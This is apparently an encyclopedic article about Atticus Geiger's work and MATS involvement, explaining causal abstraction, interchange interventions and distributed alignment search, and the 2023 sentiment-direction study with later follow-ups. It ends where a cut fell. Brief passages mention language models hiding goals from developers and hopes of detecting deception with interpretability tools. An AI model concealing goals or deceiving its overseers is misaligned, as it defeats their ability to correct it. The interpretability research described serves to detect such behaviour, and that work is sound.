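# Atticus Geiger's MATS stream on causal abstraction interpretability

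## The MATS program and Atticus Geiger's part in it

MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars, formerly SERI MATS) is a research fellowship in AI alignment and security that pairs early-career researchers with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. Atticus Geiger researches interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. His work centres on causal abstraction, a mathematical account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger and his colleagues turned it into a test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They swap part of the network's internal state between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

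Geiger has written two experimental papers with MATS scholars. One traces how language models represent sentiment, and the other describes one way the swapping test can mislead. Neel Nanda co-wrote both. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 60 MATS scholars. It is much less clear whether Geiger ever had MATS scholars of his own.

### How a MATS stream works

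A stream consists of one or more mentors, their scholars (MATS now says "fellows") and a shared research agenda. For summer 2026, MATS sorted its streams into seven tracks, including empirical research, theory and biosecurity. Applicants first submit a general application to one or more tracks. Those who get through can then apply to as many streams within those tracks as they like. MATS reviews these applications centrally before the streams begin their own screening, which can include interviews, coding tests or writing samples. Mentors had more control over selection in summer 2025, when candidates applied to work under a particular mentor, who judged the applications independently.

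Mentors' requirements vary widely. On MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, Nanda warned applicants that fewer than half of those in his training phase would go on to the research phase. Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research, wanted a project proposal from each applicant because he thinks mentoring works best when scholars drive their own projects. Other mentors propose several topics and let scholars choose.

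Most scholars work in Berkeley and some in London, normally for 40 hours a week. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is not unusual. A research manager from MATS's staff also meets most scholars weekly to help with planning and obstacles. Halfway through, scholars submit a Research Plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium. Those who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of applicants got one.

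Outside researchers often join MATS projects. Sharkey encourages his scholars to collaborate with researchers elsewhere, and some streams give a project co-mentors as well as a primary mentor. A senior author on a MATS paper may therefore be the scholar's mentor, a co-mentor, or someone who joined later with useful expertise. This matters for Geiger because the evidence of his involvement with MATS is mostly author lists.

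### From Stanford to Goodfire

Geiger studied symbolic systems and computer science at Stanford University, then earned a doctorate in linguistics there under Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard. In his undergraduate thesis, he examined whether networks that judge if one sentence follows from another do so by natural logic, a kind of logic that works directly on ordinary sentences. He continued to study what algorithms networks run, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which he wrote with Potts, Icard and Hanson Lu, applied causal abstraction to that question. His dissertation is titled *Uncovering and Inducing Interpretable Causal Structure in Deep Learning Models*. His curriculum vitae dates the end of the doctorate to December 2023, while his Mathematics Genealogy Project entry gives 2024.

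In October 2023, shortly before finishing, he started the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R, a remote non-profit, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The group offers remote research internships to students in different countries, so Geiger could supervise beginners outside MATS. Three of its members, Amir Zur, Maheep Chaudhary and Sonakshi Chauhan, co-wrote *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a 64-page treatment of the theory.

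Geiger later worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco. When Goodfire advertised a three-month research fellowship for autumn 2025, it listed his name with causal analysis, one of the research directions. It promised each fellow a senior Goodfire researcher as a collaborator. The fellowship is separate from MATS, though easy to confuse with it because both offer "fellows" a few months of work with an established researcher. On his website, Geiger describes himself as principal investigator of Pr(Ai)²R and mentions neither Goodfire nor MATS.

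### Prediction, control and understanding

Geiger gave his fullest account of what he wants from the field in an October 2024 talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (Geiger, 2024). He divided the possible benefits of interpretability into prediction, control and understanding. He thinks researchers have good tools for all three but often pick the wrong tool, or skip the comparison that would reveal the mistake.

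The tool for prediction is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations (the vectors of numbers its layers compute) and predicts a property of the input, such as a text's language. Geiger thinks probing has changed little since the mid-2010s. He pointed out that a sufficiently powerful probe measures mutual information, which is how much the activations reveal about the property. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For safety work, Geiger suggested probes that predict what the model is about to do rather than properties of what it has just read.

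Geiger was sceptical of steering, a popular technique for controlling models. In the basic version, a researcher might run angry texts and calm texts through a model, average the activations for each set, and subtract the calm average from the angry one. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes its output angrier, and subtracting it makes the output calmer. Geiger objected that one can also just ask the model to be angry, or fine-tune it on angry text, and that people who work on steering seldom compare it with these alternatives. He had not yet seen a setting in which steering was clearly better, but suggested it might be when a prompt has so many instructions, perhaps a thousand, that it would help to move some of them into the activations.

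Geiger himself helped develop a method in this area, representation fine-tuning, which adds a small trained component that reads a little information from the activations at one location and writes a little back. He hoped it would let people layer several precise adjustments, but conceded that his team had so far tested it only as an efficient form of ordinary fine-tuning.

Geiger regards mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into an algorithm that people can follow, and he does not consider prediction or control its core. As an undergraduate, he noticed that nobody had said precisely what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. His answer is to write both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The researcher then specifies where in the network each variable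 of the algorithm is located and tests this by intervening on the network. Anyone can freeze, alter and rerun any part of a neural network, while such experiments are hardly possible on the weather or the brain. This is why Geiger considers the present such a promising moment for the field.

When a questioner observed that researchers check their hypotheses about networks informally, without the full theory, Geiger replied that the full theory is almost never necessary. But he does want a standard for what counts as failure. He praised Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for testing its interpretability hypotheses seriously and then concluding that the approach was very hard, and he thought other groups left themselves too much room to declare success.

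### How Geiger would scale interpretability

In 2024 the usual plan for scaling up interpretability relied on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. No one has to specify in advance what to look for, and a second AI system labels each feature afterward by looking at the texts that activate it.

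Geiger's main objection is that the autoencoder learns only from activations as they occur in ordinary runs, never from what happens when someone changes them. He compared this to doing science without experiments. He cited the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which knowing what tends to occur together is not, in general, enough to predict the effect of an intervention. One listener objected that the distinction disappears when every variable is observable, as in a neural network. Geiger disagreed and said he had in mind data on how the rest of the run unfolds after someone alters a hidden state.

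I think the reply can be made stronger.

The equivalence holds only if ordinary runs cover every combination of values that an intervention might produce. In a network, the input determines all the activations together, so swapping part of a layer between inputs produces many combinations that never occur in an ordinary run.

Geiger also argued that anyone who can say what a feature should do already has the data to train a better detector or control method for it directly. The tool would be a probe for prediction, some form of steering for control, and distributed alignment search for understanding. He helped develop distributed alignment search, which is a method for finding where a network represents a variable. *AxBench* (2025), which he wrote with Zhengxuan Wu and others, supports his claim about control, since even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders at steering.

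But he granted that an autoencoder might find a feature nobody had thought of. This concession matters a lot for AI safety because developers may have no labelled examples of a goal that a model hides from them, and Geiger's supervised methods require someone to propose the concept first.

His own plan was to train interpretability tools on the results of interventions, and to set benchmarks and criteria for success beforehand. One such benchmark, RAVEL, measures how well a method separates pieces of information in a network and finds the components that carry each one. He also wanted researchers to stop assuming that a feature means the same thing in every context, and to stay open to features that do not correspond to directions in activation space. The most ambitious part of the plan was HyperDAS, in which a second network receives a plain-language description of a concept and selects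 where in the first network to intervene, which researchers originally had to do by hand. At the time of the talk, HyperDAS worked only in what Geiger called "a very toy setting".

### Scholars, papers and mentors

MATS did not include Geiger among the interpretability mentors it presented in 2025, who included Nanda, Sharkey and Arthur Conmy. For the summer 2025 cohort of 98 scholars and 57 mentors, MATS (2025) published a gallery that names a mentor for each project, and none of its eleven interpretability posters lists Geiger as mentor. Other cohorts are harder to check. The summer 2024 cohort had about 40 mentors, but MATS has only a "coming soon" notice where its streams should appear. Sharkey, who has since moved to Goodfire, has a stream page, MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, which gives a location and describes the fellows he is looking for. There is no comparable documentation of a cohort,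 a project or a scholar for a stream under Geiger.

There is better evidence that Geiger co-authored papers with scholars. MATS's research pages link five fellows to papers he worked on, though they do not name a mentor for any of them.

| MATS fellows | Paper | Cohort | Geiger's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskar John Hollinsworth, Curt Tigges | *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* | Not given | Third of four |
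| Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange | *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* | Summer 2023 | Third of four, in the 2024 version |
| Joseph Miller | *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | Not given | One of 29 |

The last of these, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, reviews the field's open problems. It has so many authors that it is poor evidence of a working relationship between Miller and Geiger. The other two papers come from small teams. Nanda was probably the mentor for both, though MATS does not confirm this. He is the last author on each, which in machine learning is usually the supervisor's position, and he was regularly taking MATS scholars at the time.

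The affiliations in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) fit that reading. The paper lists SERI MATS as the affiliation of Hollinsworth alone. It lists Tigges under EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and Geiger under Stanford and Pr(Ai)²R. MATS nevertheless counts both lead authors, Tigges and Hollinsworth, as its fellows.

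Makelov and Lange began the project behind the other paper in the summer 2023 cohort, while Geiger was still a doctoral student. He gave them feedback and discussed the work with them at length, but he was not an author of the preprint, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), released that November. In January 2024 he and six colleagues published a reply disputing its arguments. He is nonetheless an author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which lists Makelov and Lange under SERI MATS and Geiger under Stanford's linguistics department.

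## How interchange interventions and distributed alignment search work

The two papers by MATS scholars rely on the swapping test that Geiger and his colleagues had developed over the preceding years. The test treats the algorithm and the network as causal models. Intervening on a variable in such a model means forcing it to some value, ignoring the rule that normally sets it, and then running the remaining rules as usual.

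In a network, the activations are the variables and the weights supply the rules. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network. More exactly, there must be a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

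### The addition example

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers a, b and c. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to its value from the source input, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

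The researcher then guesses where the network stores S, say in a particular group of neurons, and makes the same swap there:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of those neurons.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and read off the answer.

If the answer is 12, the network and the algorithm match on this pair, since only their final answers have to agree. An answer of 6 suggests that swapping the neurons made no difference, while 15 suggests that the neurons carried all three numbers, not just the sum of the first two.

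A single match is weak evidence that the algorithm describes the network. Three numbers from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the outputs match on all of them, and the same holds for the place where the network stores c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely pass this test, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps tried that give a matching output.

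Whether 87% is a good score depends on the input pairs. On a yes-or-no task, an intervention that did nothing would often give the right answer by chance. Even on addition, many swaps replace a value with an equal one and should leave the output unchanged. In his lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger calls the design of these inputs essential for uncovering complex algorithms.

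### Why a variable may be spread over many neurons

The test as described assumes that some group of neurons represents S and nothing else, but a single neuron often helps to represent several things at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network that computes "p and q" to show how this can spoil the test.

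The network encodes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. One test of whether h₁ stores p uses p false and q true as the base, and both true as the source. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of p with the source value changes the output to "true". In the network, replacing the base value of h₁ with the source value changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, while h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the test fails.

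The network does represent p and q separately, but its weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains some of both. Rotating the activations back makes the first coordinate exactly p. If the researcher swaps that coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the hidden activations become 0.60 and 1.28, their total is 1.88, and the network answers "true" as predicted.

### Distributed alignment search

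In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. The method swaps only the part of the activations that lies in a chosen subspace:

h_patched = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the activations at the same place in the two runs, each a list of d numbers. R is a matrix with k rows of length d, and the rows are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying by R measures how far the two runs differ along each of the k directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ then turns those k measurements back into a change to the d activations. Everything outside the subspace keeps its value from the base run.

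In the "p and q" network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34). When k = 1, as here and in the work on sentiment, the subspace is a single direction. When k = d, the formula replaces the whole vector. When each row of R picks out one neuron, the formula gives the ordinary swap.

The search goes as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm and picks a variable in it, such as S.
2. They choose a layer, a position in the text and the number of dimensions k.
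3. They collect pairs of base and source inputs, and run the algorithm with S swapped to get the target answer for each pair. For (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) it is 12.
4. Starting from a random R, they apply the formula inside the network and obtain its probabilities for the possible answers.
5. The loss is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the target. For this pair it is −log of the probability that the network gives to 12.
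6. Gradient descent changes R to reduce the total loss over all pairs. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen.
7. The researcher computes interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs that played no part in training.

To choose the subspace size k, the researcher may have to repeat the search for many values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns k along with the rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used learned masks for the same purpose.

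### What a high score means

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks trained to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS found subspaces for the two checks with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. When they tested the hypothesis that the network stored the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance. So DAS did not give every hypothesis a high score, although these scores were measured on the training pairs and were the best of three runs.

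Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a further search within that subspace split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The subspace encoded the two words, and the relation between them was only implicit. The same check on the object-comparing network found no such split.

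They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search through. This result is relevant to the later objection that a swap can have the predicted effect through a subspace the network does not normally use.

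Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the addition example on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and ran DAS at every layer. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads left to right and cannot see the third number while it processes the second. No partial sum fitted perfectly, and the network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

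The hypothesis that a layer carries whatever determines the final total scored 100% everywhere, but it is useless because it doesn't explain how the network computes that total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measured both a hypothesis's accuracy and its strength, meaning the share of inputs it explains with some intermediate step. They then allowed different algorithms for different inputs. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 88%.

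### The general theory

A standard intervention on a causal model replaces a variable's rule outright, but a subspace swap changes part of a neuron's value and leaves the rest dependent on the base input. To cover such swaps, Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* extended the theory to "interventionals", operations that take a variable's old rule and return a new one. The paper also shows when a set of interventionals behaves like ordinary interventions on a re-described network. The re-description need not be a rotation, so the theory does not assume that networks represent concepts as directions.

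The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. The researcher chooses how to score the similarity between the network's state and the algorithm's, how likely each intervention is to be tested, and how to summarise the scores. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, scores a swap 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. An average can hide rare failures, so the paper also allows summaries based on the worst case, which may matter more for safety. It suggests that a perfectly faithful interpretation may be needed only for some kinds of input.

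Other interpretability methods can be described in the same terms. Ablation, which disables part of a network, corresponds to an algorithm with a single on-off variable. It can show that the network uses a concept, but not how. A sparse autoencoder is an approximate re-description of the network, because it never reconstructs the activations exactly. Steering can push activations to values that no input would produce, so it may control a network without revealing how the network reasons.

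A swapping test establishes results only for the kind of intervention the researcher tried. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that DAS checks for a regularity across pairs of inputs, which is weaker than a counterfactual claim, in Pearl's sense, about an individual case.

### How DAS compares with other methods

Methods that share a theory can be compared on the same test. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) presented the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks measures how well a method finds a given variable inside a language model. Besides DAS, they tried sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation), raw neurons, and swapping the entire activation vector. They trained a mask to select the relevant autoencoder features, principal components or neurons.

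The tasks include multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, two-digit addition, and RAVEL, which asks about the continent, country and language of cities. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Task and variable | DAS | Raw neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Entire vector |
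|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| ARC (Easy): position of the answer | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Addition: carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
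| RAVEL: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS did best throughout, and the sparse autoencoder did worse than raw neurons. Results were similar on Gemma-2 2B, except on addition. DAS also had the lowest error on GPT-2 small, where the task was to identify which person in a sentence receives an object.

These results support Geiger's doubts about sparse autoencoders, with three reservations. He is joint first author of the benchmark. DAS learns its directions by optimizing for the measure that the benchmark reports, while the autoencoders were already trained and supervision was used only to fit the mask that selected among their features. The comparison also doesn't test whether autoencoders can find features nobody had proposed, an advantage Geiger granted they might have.

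Addition was the hard case. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32, because 0 + 7 carries nothing. No method did better than chance on Gemma-2, and the methods showed only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace can capture.

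The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition on the same benchmark, partly tested this second possibility. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered the variable-finding track, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised average accuracy from 75 to 84% for continent, from 58 to 70% for country and from 63 to 72% for language. On the carried-one variable, it scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS.

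A more flexible method may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Arad and colleagues raise this concern and call for more controls. The simpler extension did about as well as the more powerful one, which is somewhat reassuring, but the gains on RAVEL still need to be tested with those controls.

### Refinements in 2026

An accuracy of 70% could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing these cases. Geiger, by then at Goodfire, is one of its two senior authors.

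Their method draws a graph in which each input is a point. It joins two inputs if swapping the variable between them works in both directions. A group of inputs that are nearly all joined to one another is a "bucket" on which the hypothesis holds. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and examine what the inputs in each bucket have in common.

In a toy example, GPT-2 small had learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C". At an intermediate layer, DAS found a subspace that behaved like the final answer on about 78% of swaps. In the main group of inputs, "A and B" was false, so the final answer was C. The subspace therefore tracked C, and the algorithm needed a separate variable for "A and B". Li and colleagues had started with only the algorithm's output, and they recovered the whole algorithm by repeating the procedure on that new variable.

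They also studied how Gemma-2 2B retrieves an item from a list of ten groups, such as people and the drinks they pour. The hypothesis that the model looks up the group by its position held for groups near the start and end of the list but failed in the middle. Accuracy was 98% on inputs that the classifier assigned to the good bucket. An earlier paper had found the same pattern by inspecting the positions one at a time, so the contribution here was finding it automatically.

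Their result on RAVEL is less favorable to DAS. A variant trained to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B reached only 14.3% accuracy on new examples, but about 98% within buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. High accuracy within a bucket is easy to achieve, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing. Swaps between languages mostly failed, and Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups without representing language in general.

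The method still needs someone to supply a task and a first hypothesis, and most hypotheses tested had a single variable. Other work in 2026 has focused on controls. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how language models handle negation, compares the effect of disrupting each learned subspace with that of disrupting a random subspace of the same size. This guards against mistaking general damage to the network for evidence about a particular variable.

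*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried one in two versions of a model from different stages of training, but did not reliably find it. It used pairs in which the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer, so an intervention that did nothing would earn no credit. The learned subspaces took up more than half of the available dimensions, but on new problems they produced the predicted answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. Accuracy was also low on the problems used to select them, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting cannot be the main explanation.

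## Finding a direction for sentiment in language models

Tigges and colleagues used distributed alignment search to test whether a language model represents positive and negative feeling along a single direction in its activations. If so, "wonderful" should lie towards one end of a line, "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words in between. They posted the paper in October 2023 and later retitled it *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*.

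The two MATS scholars on the team, Curt Tigges and Oskar John Hollinsworth, name Nanda as their mentor and Geiger as a secondary mentor. MATS's pages don't make Nanda's role clear. Hollinsworth worked mainly on finding the direction and Tigges on how the model uses it. Geiger suggested testing the direction on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment ratings, and counting how often an intervention flips the model's answer.

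### Five ways to look for the direction

The experiments used GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, all small even for 2023. To find the direction, the team generated toy film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ___, I ___ed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the blanks with either two positive words or two negative ones, so a model that follows the sentiment continues with a word like "great" or "terrible".

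They then recorded the activations at the adjective and tried five methods:

- Mean difference subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- Principal component analysis, also without labels, takes the direction of greatest variation.
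- Logistic regression trains a probe to tell positive from negative and takes its weights as the direction.
- DAS learns the direction whose swap between a positive and a negative review most changes the model's answer.

Of the five, only DAS learns from interventions.

Tigges and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, similarity ranged from 0.73 (DAS and K-means) to 0.99 (logistic regression and mean difference). A random direction's similarity to any of the five was at most 0.03. The team concluded that the five methods give noisy estimates of the same direction. Some of this agreement comes from the setup, though, because all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives in the same sentence, where little except sentiment varies.

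The team then tried the directions on ordinary text, using web pages from OpenWebText. They picked out the tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) that lay furthest along each direction and had GPT-4 label them as positive, negative or neutral. The labels matched the direction 78 to 89% of the time, but the team checked the labels only briefly. Neutral words filled the large middle of the range.

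A word's position along the direction also depends on context. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" is on the negative side in GPT-2 small's early layers and moves to the positive side in later layers. Across 27 such examples, the negated word changed sides in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

### Testing whether the direction has an effect

None of this shows that the model uses the direction, so the team tested that by swapping activations along it between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4b. They left everything else unchanged and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They used toy reviews with new adjectives, then 460 pairs of phrases from the Treebank. The table gives each method's result at its best layer, in per cent, alongside the GPT-4 comparison from GPT-2 small.

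| Method | Flipped answers, toy reviews | Flipped answers, Treebank | Agreement with GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100 | 53.5 | 86 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 | 89 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 | 80 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 | 78 |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7 | 12.3 | 81 |
| Random direction | 0 | 0.6 | not tested |

Every method beat the random direction by a wide margin, even on real reviews very different from the template, which is good evidence for a causal effect. The swaps generalized best to the Treebank at layers near the middle of the model, which suggests the direction is not just a property of individual words.

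But the methods differ much more here than you would expect from their cosine similarities. DAS flipped three times as many Treebank answers as any other method, while logistic regression was slightly better at picking out emotional words. DAS may come closest to the direction the model uses. Or, because it trains on the effect of swaps, it may find a direction that is unusually good at changing answers. Tigges and colleagues were aware of the second possibility and kept the simpler methods as a check.

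DAS did worse on the Treebank with two or three dimensions than with one, flipping 49.0% and 39.4% of answers respectively. The extra dimensions probably fitted quirks of the toy reviews, so this result doesn't show whether one dimension is enough for sentiment in general.

Finally, the team tested steering. They gave GPT-2 small the start of an enthusiastic review and subtracted larger and larger multiples of the direction from its activations. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. The team gave this result less weight than the swaps because they were concerned that steering could produce abnormal activations.

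### Sentiment stored at commas and names

Tigges then traced how sentiment gets from the emotional words to the model's answer through attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. In the toy reviews, heads at the end of GPT-2 small's prompt read the adjective and verb directly. The model also has heads that copy the sentiment to the second "movie", a neutral word, where later heads read it. The whole mechanism involves nine heads. Swapping only the sentiment direction at the adjective and verb flipped 58.3% of answers, compared with 97% for swapping everything the nine heads read there.

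Tigges and colleagues call this process summarization, though it doesn't involve writing summaries. The model collects information about sentiment at a token that has no sentiment of its own, then uses the information stored there later.

The pattern was clearer in a harder task that used short stories. In each story, one character loves parties and another hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this. Its attention heads attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties", then moved information from there to the later mention of John's name and to the word "feels".

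To test how much the commas matter, the team swapped in the opposite preference and measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Swapping the phrases along with their commas reduced the gap by 75%. Swapping only the phrases reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%, so the two commas carried about as much of the relevant information as the words before them. The team kept each head's attention pattern fixed throughout, because otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas.

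In a version with full stops, the team inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference, such as a description of John's hat. The longer this filler was, the more effect swapping the full stops had relative to swapping the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no filler, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

### Removing the direction from real reviews

The paper's best-known result comes from removing the direction. The team took Treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

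Next they ablated the direction only at commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the total loss. This is a large effect, given that the reviews had not been edited to put commas at the end of emotional phrases. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, barely more. Apparently most of what commas contribute to this task lies along the sentiment direction.

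The "nearly half" figure depends on the measure. The gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" shrank by 71% when the team ablated the direction everywhere, but by 18% when they ablated it only at commas. By that measure, commas account for about a quarter of the effect. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, and a small change in the scores can flip an answer when the two scores are close.

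### One direction or an average of several

Tigges and colleagues listed several limitations. They had tried many settings and metrics on small datasets, which makes it easy to get good results by chance. They had mostly ignored the parts of the network other than attention heads, and the mechanisms they found did not account for all of the models' performance. They hoped that similar tools might one day detect deception, but conceded that it may be naive to expect a single "deception direction".

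Their biggest doubt was whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or just the main thing several more specific directions have in common. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe good and bad outcomes of 221 everyday events, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. Each positive text therefore has a negative counterpart with the same event, tone and kind of reader.

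In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between positive and negative texts pointed almost the same way for new events as for the training events, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. For individual pairs, however, this shared direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference, so it leaves out a lot of how a model represents a particular positive or negative sentence. Some of the rest must come from the different wording of the two texts, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added the tone component to Llama's activations, the tone of its output changed and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of cases.

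In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a single sentiment direction from short stories about nine emotions, without any positive or negative labels. Ablating it lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points across three language models, while ablating random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The largest drop is close to the 38-point drop reported in 2023, but the spread suggests that models depend on such a direction to very different degrees.

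*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) shows that comparisons with random directions can exaggerate the effect of an ablation. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues derived directions for eight emotions, including joy, anger and fear, in two small Qwen2.5 models. Ablating all eight at one layer lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points in both models, compared with less than 1 point for random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. But a random subspace contains very little of a model's activity, so removing it changes little. In the smaller model, the emotion ablation made a change about six times as large as the random ablation did.

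When Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion ablation down to the same size as the random one, it lowered scores on the tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than the random one did. On film reviews the extra loss was at most 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The 2023 paper describes no such matching for its random directions, so its "less than 1%" is a weak baseline. Still, the new figures don't refute the old ones, because Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions at a single layer, while the 2023 team removed a sentiment direction at every layer. Khan and colleagues also found that steering with a direction trained on sentiment labels shifted the models' answers more than steering with the emotion-based one in every setting.

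### Does summarization occur in other models?

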